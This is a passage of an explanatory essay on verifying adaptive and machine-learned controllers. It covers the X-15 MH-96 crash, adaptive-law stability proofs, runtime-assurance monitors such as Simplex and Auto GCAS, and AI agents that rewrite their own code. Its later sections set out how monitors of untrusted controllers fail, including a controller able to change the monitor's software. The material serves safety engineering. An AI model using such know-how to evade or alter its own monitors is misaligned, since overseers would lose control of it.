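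*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare and colleagues, 2023) reuses the search from the old network's verification instead of its conclusion. The method keeps the list of case splits that worked for the old network and starts from it when checking the new one. In the two-node example, splitting at zero is still useful after the weight changes, and only the arithmetic within each case needs repeating. On average, the tool was 3.8 times as fast as starting again for the ACAS Xu networks and 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers. The method suits small changes that keep the network's structure, such as rounding the weights to save memory. After extensive retraining, the old splits may help little.

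Even with this shortcut, somebody has to run the check again before the new network goes into service. If a system retrains itself every hour and the check takes a day, it must wait or run an unverified network. Its designers also have to decide in advance what the system does when the solver gives no answer, as happened with four of the 45 networks on one property. Keeping the last verified version in service is an obvious choice, if that version still works in the conditions that prompted the retraining.

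## The X-15 and flight controllers that adjust themselves

Unlike a retrained collision-avoidance network, which can stay on the ground until engineers have checked it, a controller that adjusts itself in flight uses each new setting at once. In the 1960s, NASA and the US Air Force tried such a controller, the MH-96, on one of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft. It continually changed the strength of its own corrections. That aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Control theorists have since found adaptive methods that they can prove stable, but they have also found that those proofs easily fail when the model they rely on leaves something out.

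### Why one setting was not enough

Control surfaces work by deflecting air, so their effect depends on dynamic pressure, which increases with the density of the air and the square of the speed. The X-15 dropped from a bomber at 45,000 feet and could climb above 350,000 feet, where dynamic pressure is almost zero. At other points in its flights, the pressure reached 1,889 pounds per square foot.

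The controller multiplied each error by a number, the gain, to set how far a control surface moved. The constant k in the cruise control example is a gain. A gain that suits thin air is much too strong in dense air, where it can make the loop unstable. Engineers can store a schedule of gains for different speeds and altitudes, but this requires reliable air measurements in flight and good prior knowledge of the aerodynamics. Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, traces the search for self-adjusting autopilots to this problem in the early 1950s.

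NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) says the Air Force studied the idea in 1956 and then tried it on two jet fighters. Neither could fly through a wide enough range of conditions to test it fully, so the Air Force ordered a version for the X-15. That version first flew in December 1961.

### Raising the gain until the loop oscillates

The MH-96, built by Honeywell, worked like this in pitch and roll:

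1. It converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, smoothed over a fraction of a second.
2. It compared that rate with the measured one, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the control surfaces.
3. A filter picked out any oscillation at the frequency where the loop would begin to shake if the gain were too high.
4. If the oscillation was smaller than a preset level, the system raised the gain. If it was larger, the system lowered the gain.

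The critical gain is the gain at which the control loop just begins to oscillate on its own. The MH-96 was designed to keep its gain there, and *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes it as working "at the cusp of dynamic instability". If thinner air reduced the effect of the control surfaces by three quarters, the critical gain rose to about four times its earlier value. The MH-96 raised its gain to match, so the aircraft responded to the stick much as before.

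The method needed no air data and little advance knowledge of the aircraft. In a simulator, NASA engineers changed the X-15's stability so much that nobody could have flown it unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. Pilots preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere and for re-entry. In other phases of flight, they rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s.

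Pilots also found that the automation could counteract their commands. On the fourth test flight with the MH-96, in 1962, Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an automatic mode was holding the angle of attack, and the aircraft strayed far from its planned course.

The gain also spent much of its time away from the critical value. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, X-15 pilot Milton Thompson and James Welsh explain two ways this happened. Turbulence, electrical noise and busy stick movements all contain some of the frequency that the filter was meant to detect, so the system reduced the gain unnecessarily. The opposite error was more dangerous. A large, slow signal could push the electronics to their limit, which hid any small oscillation on top of it, and the system kept raising the gain until the loop became unstable.

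The oscillation then grew until the surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, and it sustained itself at that size, which engineers call a limit cycle. On two flights, this saturation briefly left the X-15 uncontrollable in roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Adams was to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. One used a probe driven by an ordinary commercial motor, which had caused no trouble on lower flights. In thinner air, the motor's high voltage began to arc (NASA, 2015). The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

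| Time | In the aircraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | Launch at 45,000 feet | |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet the motor starts to arc | Data from the aircraft become erratic; the flight controller says the flight is on track |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports two malfunction lights | The flight controller acknowledges |
| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings further than planned; the nose starts to drift right | A colleague tells the flight controller that Adams has a control problem |
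| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing pitch and roll damping | The flight controller says he is "looking real good" |
| 10:33:05 | Adams changes to the left-hand stick | The flight controller says he is in good shape |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin | The flight controller asks him to put the experiment away and turn on the camera |
| 10:34:30 | The spin ends in a steep, inverted dive | |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate | |
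| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up | |

#### A gain that fell too low

The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain down. In dense air this would hardly have mattered, because even the lowest gain gave acceptable handling. Above the atmosphere, the X-15 steered with small rockets. The MH-96 used its own gain as the measure of when they were needed, switching them on when the average gain rose to 90 per cent and off when it fell to 60 per cent.

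The noise therefore kept the rockets off for most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere, and no light or dial showed Adams that they were off. According to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets happened to come back on just before each planned manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded as he expected.

Soon after the highest point, Adams apparently realised that something was wrong and took over with the left-hand stick, which fired a separate set of rocket controls directly. For one of the experiments, his main attitude instrument was set so that a needle that normally showed sideways error showed roll instead. Adams seems to have read the needle as sideways error and steered the nose further off course. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at around five times the speed of sound.

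#### A gain that stayed too high

During the spin, Adams's large stick movements and the rapid rotation masked the small oscillation that would normally have brought the gain down, so all the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, diving into denser air. Air at 60,000 feet is more than 15 times as dense as at 120,000, so the critical gain was falling fast and the MH-96 needed to reduce its gain to match.

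The tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and the saturated electronics prevented the gain reduction that should have followed. Because the X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke apart at around 60,000 feet.

### The controller, the pilot and the display

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident in which a crew died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Adaptation was not the only cause. The MH-96 controller switched off the rockets without alerting the pilot. The pilot then misread an instrument, which turned the aircraft's drift into a spin. Later, the MH-96 sustained the oscillation that produced the destructive loads.

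Adams could have disengaged the MH-96 when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to. Barshi and colleagues conclude that this would probably have prevented the final oscillation. He could also have turned the gain down by hand, but he had no indication of the gain and was dealing with several faults at once while trying to complete an experiment. The accident board speculated that he was prone to disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues find no sign that this affected him during the climb or the experiments.

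They place more weight on the aircraft's design and on ground control, neither of which warned Adams that his controls and data might be unreliable. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called off the experiments at the first clear signs of trouble. NASA's article adds that ground staff assumed the pilot understood the situation better than they did. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise trace the loss of control to how the electrical, control and instrument failures interacted and misled the pilot.

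Thompson and Welsh still hold that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to cope with real conditions. I find no reason in the later accounts to disagree.

The gain had fixed limits, but a maximum that was safe at 250,000 feet caused instability at 100,000 feet. Fixed limits protect the aircraft only if every value within them is safe in the current flight conditions.

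#### A later reconstruction

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), the control theorists Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a model of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, spun and developed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

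A modern adaptive controller, given the same fault, completed the flight. The simulation shows that one plausible fault could make the MH-96 fail and that a better design could withstand it. It does not support the broader conclusion by Dydek and colleagues that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, and Thompson and Welsh describe noise acting on the gain and the rockets, not a weakened tail. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic controller that could not misread an instrument.

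### An adaptive law with a proof

The MH-96's designers had no proof that its adjustments would keep the aircraft stable. Later theorists started from the proof instead. Take a process with one variable x, which should be zero, and an unknown constant a:

dx/dt = ax + u

If a is positive, x grows on its own. The controller pushes back with u = −kx, which works if k is larger than a, but nobody knows a. The adaptive law raises k for as long as there is an error:

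dk/dt = γx², with γ > 0

The number γ sets the speed of adaptation. For the proof, choose any number K larger than a and define an energy-like quantity of Lyapunov's kind that counts both the error and the distance of k from K:

V = x²/2 + (k − K)²/2γ

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = x(a − k)x + (k − K)x² = −(K − a)x²

The changing gain k has cancelled out. Since K is larger than a, V can never rise, so x and k both stay bounded. Barbalat's lemma, a standard step that Lavretsky (2024) includes in his course outline in *Adaptive Control*, then shows that x goes to zero.

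Suppose a = 1, γ = 1, x starts at 1 and k at 0. The error first grows to about 1.4, because k is still too small, and then dies away. The gain k settles at about 2.4, and the controller has stabilised the process without identifying the value of a.

### What the model left out

The proof assumes that the command acts immediately, the sensor is exact and the equation describes the whole process. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and colleagues, among them Gunter Stein, showed what can happen when a small part is missing. Their model of the process was

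dy/dt = −y + 2u

In this model, u = −ky is stable for every positive k, so raising the gain can do no harm. The real process in their example also had a fast part between the command u and its effect v:

d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u

This part settles in a fraction of a second, about 15 times as fast as the rest, and an engineer might reasonably ignore it. Putting v in place of u in the first equation and combining the two gives

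d³y/dt³ + 31 d²y/dt² + 259 dy/dt + (229 + 458k)y = 0

An equation of this form, with positive coefficients, is stable only if the product of the two middle numbers exceeds the last one:

31 × 259 > 229 + 458k, or k < 17.03

Above a gain of about 17, the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second and the oscillation grows. At that frequency, the fast part delays the response so much that y moves opposite to the command.

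The adaptive law, dk/dt = γy², can raise the gain k but never lower it, so any persistent vibration in the sensor signal pushes k up. With γ = 1 and a vibration of size 0.5 at 16.1 radians per second, k climbs from 0 to 17 in roughly 45 seconds. The climb speeds up because a higher gain amplifies the vibration.

Rohrs and colleagues used a fuller version of the law, in which the process follows a reference model and a second gain acts on the command. The gains in this version can fall as well as rise, but the result was similar. A command containing the critical frequency made the system unstable, and so did a steady command combined with a small vibration in the output.

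Karl Johan Åström, another control theorist, pointed out that such failures depend on the frequencies in the command, and that enough slow movement helps keep the gains near good values. His point fairly limits the example, but an aircraft's designers cannot choose its turbulence. The X-15 also had fast dynamics of its own. Its tail could resonate, so engineers added a filter to suppress the resonant frequency. The filter's delay then made limit cycles more likely, and NASA reports that the engineers reached a compromise only by lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

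### Repairs and their assumptions

Theorists responded by restricting how the law may adapt:

| Repair | Change to the law | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | The gain stops changing while the error is small | Engineers know how large noise and disturbances can be |
| Projection | The gain cannot leave a fixed range | The range includes a gain that works and none that is unstable |
| Leakage | The gain drifts back towards a chosen value | The chosen value is reasonably good, and disturbances are limited |
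| Slower adaptation | γ is smaller | The process changes slowly, and disturbances do not last |
| Saturation correction | The law ignores error caused by an actuator at its limit | Engineers know the actuator's limits |

In the Rohrs example, projection with an upper limit of 10 would keep the gain safely below 17. Slower adaptation alone would only delay the failure of the simple law. With γ a hundred times smaller, the gain would take about 75 minutes instead of 45 seconds to reach 17. That might be longer than the flight, but slower adaptation would make the controller slow to respond to damage.

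Projection would have been harder on the X-15 because the safe range changed with altitude. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) therefore presents a redesign that combines adaptation with a schedule of gains and corrects for saturated actuators. The redesign again requires some of the advance knowledge that self-adjustment was meant to make unnecessary.

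Other proofs also depend on conditions. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove that their system stays within limits if commands change slowly enough, but a pilot fighting a spin may not be able to change them that slowly. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) deals with actuator speed limits like the one the X-15's tail reached. Its solution uses a filter, which adds lag and requires a more complex controller.

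### Neural networks on an F-15

In the 2000s NASA flew adaptive neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter. The networks changed their weights in flight to help the aircraft cope with unforeseen damage. They added corrections to a conventional controller's commands instead of replacing the controller.

NASA let pilots use the research controller only in part of the aircraft's normal range of speeds and altitudes. A limiter kept the networks' corrections inside a window that could move only slowly. If a correction stayed at the edge of the window for too long, the computers returned the aircraft to its standard flight controls. The pilot could do the same with a switch.

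In one set of flight tests, reported by John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes in 2007, software held one of the two horizontal tail surfaces still, as if it had jammed. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, both with and without adaptation. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but in roll it brought a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. A system can therefore reduce the error it measures and still make the aircraft harder to fly.

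Switching off the experiment worked well as an override partly because the damage was simulated, so the pilot got back an undamaged F-15. If a tail surface had really jammed, switching off would have left the pilot flying a damaged aircraft with a controller designed for an undamaged one.

NASA later took a more cautious approach for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed-gain controller does most of the steering, and an adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA describes the method as simple, predictable and directly tied to classical stability margins. In 2013 an F/A-18 fighter flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories to test it. The method resembles the MH-96's, but the rocket's basic controller does not depend on finding the edge of instability.

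### Why aviation guidance covers frozen models

Stability margins are one reason adaptive controllers are hard to certify. According to *L1 adaptive control*, flight control laws for commercial aircraft are approved using gain and phase margins, which engineers compute for every operating condition. A gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, explains that these margins assume a linear system and do not apply while a controller is adapting. They apply again once its settings stop changing, but adaptation is most active during demanding manoeuvres, when the margins matter most. The thesis proposes numerical substitutes.

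Machine learning adds another difficulty, because a network may have thousands of adjustable weights instead of a few gains. In 2024 the European regulator EASA published guidance that covers models trained before approval and then frozen, but not models that keep learning in operation. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates the safety assurance of "learned" AI, which is static in service, from that of "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has drafted a development standard that concentrates on models trained offline. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

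The guidance leaves out continued learning but does not ban it. A manufacturer could still try to make a special case to a regulator, but it would have no agreed method to follow. Engineers can still improve a frozen model by training a new version on the ground, checking it and seeking approval for it, much as they do with other software.

The approval process explains the preference for frozen models. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that current certification requires correct and complete specifications before operation, and relies on predictable behaviour, well-defined operating conditions and, ultimately, a human who can take over. Tests and proofs apply to the version engineers examined. If each aircraft learned separately, there would also be no common version to recall, unlike with the A320's L104 software.

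The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) observes that aviation has not yet decided how much authority to give intelligent machines. Its proposed conditions include a check on whether a permission remains valid when the software's behaviour changes.

Freezing is a drawback in the emergencies that motivated the F-15 experiments. An aircraft with a jammed tail needs a new way to fly within seconds, and no regulator can review a new model in that time. Engineers would have to get advance approval for the adaptation process and for limits on it that would keep the aircraft safe even if the learning component made a bad adjustment.

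## Learned controllers inside a trusted safety limit

Runtime assurance is one way to set such limits: a simple trusted monitor checks what an untrusted controller is about to do, and replaces its command when the system is about to become unsafe. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and its fallback, so developers can change the learned part without proving the whole system safe again. The F-16 fighter uses runtime assurance to stop pilots flying into the ground, and engineers have put similar limits around machine-learned controllers in an experimental jet, Google's data centres and a Japanese chemical plant. The limits fail when the monitor models the danger wrongly, receives bad sensor data or has no safe fallback.

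### Simplex: a design for changing software

The best-known version, Simplex, began as an answer to a factory problem. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that turned down a proven process improvement because the last change to its control code had halted production. Redundant computers don't solve this. If engineers upgrade one computer in three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the one that still works.

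Simplex has three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system but may be impossible to verify, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches to the backup when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

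Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, so it does not have to determine whether a command is correct. In the 1995 demonstration, the software kept a pendulum upright while audience members inserted their own bugs into the complex controller. The audience could improve the balancing but could not make it worse than the simple controller's.

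The untrusted part can also be a person. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine and has to be safe whatever the patient does. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the 747's control laws, can stabilise.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that checking the monitor does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when that controller changes. This is an advantage over the collision-avoidance networks, where every retraining put the old proofs in doubt. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

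### Switching before it is too late

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. This example from Hobbs and colleagues shows why the monitor cannot simply watch for collisions. It has to keep the car in the smaller set of states from which the fallback, here full braking, still works. The stopping-distance formula from Line 14 applies here too. With a distance s left, the car can stop in time when

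v²/2d ≤ s

With d = 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres.

Checking this condition on the car's current position is not enough. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 41 metres from the wall. The condition holds, with a metre to spare. If the learned controller now accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check, the car covers 2 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second. It now needs 41.2 metres to stop but has only 39. The monitor brakes at once, but the car still hits the wall at about 17 km/h.

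To fix this, the monitor tests the state the car would be in after the command. At 20 metres per second, it must then start braking with about 43.2 metres left. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, it must start 6 metres earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the time between checks.

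The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module switches back when the system is safe and stable. A poorly designed rule would make the car alternate between full throttle and full braking. To prevent this, designers can keep the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition, or they can use a filter that changes each command as little as possible. With 42.5 metres left at 20 metres per second, Simplex would replace an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared with full braking, while the filter would reduce it to about 1.2, the highest value that still lets the car stop in time.

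*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the fallback controller's plans while the system runs, so the fallback itself does not need to be verified. The system always stores a checked plan that ends in a safe state. It accepts a new command only if it can find another such plan to carry out after that command. Otherwise, it carries out the stored plan. In the paper's case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

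### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force pilots flew 34 F-16s into the ground, killing 24 people, according to Fabara (2012). Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, takes control when a crash is imminent.

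In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three orders to recover. Auto GCAS acted at the same time as the third order, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had understood the danger early but could not control the student's aircraft.

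#### How it predicts a crash

The system uses the aircraft's position and motion, a model of its performance and a digital terrain map to repeatedly calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. When that path would pass too close to the terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre and hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

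The calculation resembles the car's, with the pull-up in place of the brakes. In a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses 177 metres of height every second. A 5g pull leaves roughly 4g to bend its path upwards, so the height lost in the pull-up is about

(v²/4g) × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 metres

If rolling level takes one second first, the last chance to act comes at about 650 metres, or 2,100 feet.

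#### Why false activations mattered

Making the system pull up much earlier, as a cautious designer would, risks false pull-ups. A pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would remove the protection. The developers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the developers decided that the system could act no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when pulling up could still prevent a crash. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system does not interrupt anyone who has the situation under control. In the example dive, it can act at an altitude of about 910 metres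 or lower.

Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS pull-up, trigger one themselves or turn the system off. They can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, which gives less protection. The system does not depend on this human override, so it still works when the pilot is unconscious. By contrast, the pilots of the 737 MAX had to act quickly to stop an automatic function they did not know about. F-16 pilots learn about Auto GCAS in training, and the manoeuvre is the one they would fly themselves.

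#### The record

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said in December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports that Israel is buying the system. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) and an older Lockheed Martin page, *Auto GCAS*, give the same numbers, so the 2026 count may leave out recent cases.

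Some of the pilots might in theory have recovered without the system. Popular Science reports that two regained consciousness during the pull-ups, which began about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, and helped complete them. But the system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, so they would have had very little time. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

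In Auto GCAS, the untrusted controller is the pilot, and Hobbs and Li note that the system contains no machine learning. Its record is good evidence that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify, but that record covers only one danger, flying into the ground, and engineers have a map of the terrain.

### Machine-learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Machine-learned software first flew it in December 2022, under a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In September 2023 the software flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

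Software on the aircraft detects unsafe motion and can disconnect the experimental controller. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect it, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. An airliner's approval process would hardly have allowed changes on that scale in under a year. The developers did not have to treat each new version as a new aircraft because the standard F-16 controls were always available as a backup.

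The limits did not let the software revise itself in flight. It had learned in simulation, and people decided which version to load. The 21 flights also provide little evidence about how often such a pilot would fail without anyone on board to take over.

Testing has since moved towards more realistic tasks. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 training jet. DARPA and the Air Force are also flying F-16s with a newer autonomy kit. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes these tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that a person supervises and can take over or stop the software, but the software does not wait for approval of each action.

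### Cooling systems and a chemical column

Learned controllers are easier to try in industrial plants, because temperatures and liquid levels there usually change over minutes and most equipment has a conventional controller to fall back on.

#### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google began using neural networks from its AI company DeepMind to recommend settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in its data centres. Operators reviewed each recommendation and carried it out, which took a lot of work. In 2018 the companies announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly. Operators could now override the system by stopping it, rather than by blocking actions in advance.

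Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use. The software discards settings whose predicted effects are too uncertain, picks the most efficient of the rest, and checks them against safety limits defined by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checks them against its own limits before adjusting any equipment. Conventional rules take over automatically if the AI system fails, or whenever operators choose to leave AI control.

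The double check guards against a fault in the software or in the link between the two systems, but not against a danger that both lists of limits omit.

Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by about 12 per cent at first and by about 30 per cent after nine months, as it gathered more data. The operators' limits still applied as the controller improved. Google acknowledged that it had kept those limits narrow and given up some savings as a result. In a later trial of a similar method at two commercial buildings, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) measured savings of about 9 and 13 per cent, which suggests that the earlier result should not be taken as typical.

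#### The ENEOS column

For 35 days from 17 January 2022, software from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, at a chemical plant. The plant belonged to JSR at the time and soon afterwards became part of ENEOS Materials. The controller had to keep the product pure and the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not managed all three at once, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand.

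The software learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its decisions with past operating data and connected it to the real valves through the plant's existing control system. That system kept its safety functions, so protection stayed separate from control, as in a reactor.

The trial ran for 840 hours. A failure-free run of that length shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that serious failures happen less than about once every 280 hours. The evidence became stronger when ENEOS Materials adopted the system permanently in March 2023, after nearly a year of operation. The company reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were about 40 per cent lower than under manual control. The same model had worked in both summer and winter, and engineers kept using it unchanged after a maintenance shutdown. In 2025 Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco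 reported that several such controllers were running part of a gas plant.

The ENEOS result therefore supports using a model that learns before it enters service. Google's system is closer to one that keeps learning, but its safety came from the part that did not change.

#### Guidance from the security agencies

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Other US agencies and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes.

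The agencies ask plant owners to understand the risks of AI, use it only where the benefits justify them, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and failsafes. They advise against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions. They want owners to be able to keep the plant running when the AI fails, and they share Bainbridge's concern that staff who rely on automation may lose the skills this requires.

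The guidance is not binding. Its main recommendations fit the Google and ENEOS designs well, since both use AI to improve efficiency and leave protection to conventional systems. The recommendations are less useful to an owner who wants an AI system to respond to a new kind of emergency, where the efficiency decision and the safety decision may be the same.

### Where the limits fail

#### The model of danger

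The monitor's prediction of what the fallback will achieve may be wrong. If the road in the braking example is wet and the brakes deliver 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor brakes with 43.2 metres left, the car hits the wall at about 49 km/h. Designers can assume the worst deceleration they expect, but then on every dry road the car brakes almost twice as far from the wall as necessary. Pilots would have turned off the F-16's system if it had been that cautious.

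A monitor also gives no protection against dangers its designers left out. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, so it would not stop a pilot, human or learned, from running out of fuel or hitting another aircraft. Engineers can add more monitors, but their commands may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. That priority is sensible, but engineers have to set one in advance for every pair of dangers.

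The problem is worse where nobody can define the danger in measurable terms. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that control engineers need to move beyond known safe sets to unforeseen events. A monitor for a chemical column can compare the liquid level with a number, but a guard on a general AI agent has no such number for harmful advice or misleading research.

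#### Sensing

If the car's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 5 metres, the monitor brakes 5 metres too late, and the car hits the wall at about 15 km/h. A false reading can also make the monitor cause the accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation unit could make an F-16 roll upside down and pull towards the ground. On Qantas flight 72, an automatic protection pushed the nose down because of false data.

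Auto GCAS checks its own inputs and does not act if a system it depends on has failed. This is the right choice when the pilot is alert, but it leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected. The same rule would be more dangerous if a learned controller were flying the aircraft with nobody on board. *Science of Safe AI* makes the more general point that a monitor often lacks ground truth, the correct answer to compare its observations with.

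#### The fallback

Braking works as the car's fallback because a stationary car is safe. An aircraft's fallback has to be a manoeuvre, and no manoeuvre works in every flight condition. Auto GCAS does not act when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high, because pulling up could then make the aircraft uncontrollable. Damage can also remove the fallback, as a real tail jam would have done in the F-15 experiments.

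Loss of skill can likewise weaken a human fallback, such as the chemical plant's operators, who used to adjust the column's valves by hand.

#### The monitor itself

All of this works only if the monitor keeps running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety controller and decision module must run in every control cycle, so a crash in the operating system beneath them can make the whole system unsafe. Sha lists protection from the complex software among the properties engineers must verify, and suggests putting the simple controller on a separate chip.

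In one prototype of the 1995 design, three computers monitored one another, and the two healthy ones could remove the third from control even if an attacker had full administrator rights on it. Sha and colleagues proved this for attacks confined to one computer, so the proof does not cover an untrusted controller that can also change the software on the other two.

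## AI agents that rewrite their own code

A runtime monitor protects a system only if the software it watches cannot change the monitor. Some AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, can now edit the code they run on. An early design for a self-modifying program, the Gödel machine, could change anything about itself, including its checking procedure, but only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Self-modifying agents built since then rely on tests instead of proofs.

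### Proving each change first

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One interacts with the outside world and earns rewards, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u, typically the total reward expected over the machine's remaining lifetime.

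The proof searcher tries out short programs that write a possible rewrite together with a proof about it. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a valid rule of inference or recording an observed fact about the machine's memory, so an invalid step cannot get in. A checking routine then looks for a last line of this form:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

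If it finds one before t₁, it runs the rewrite at t₁. The machine has no other way to start a rewrite.

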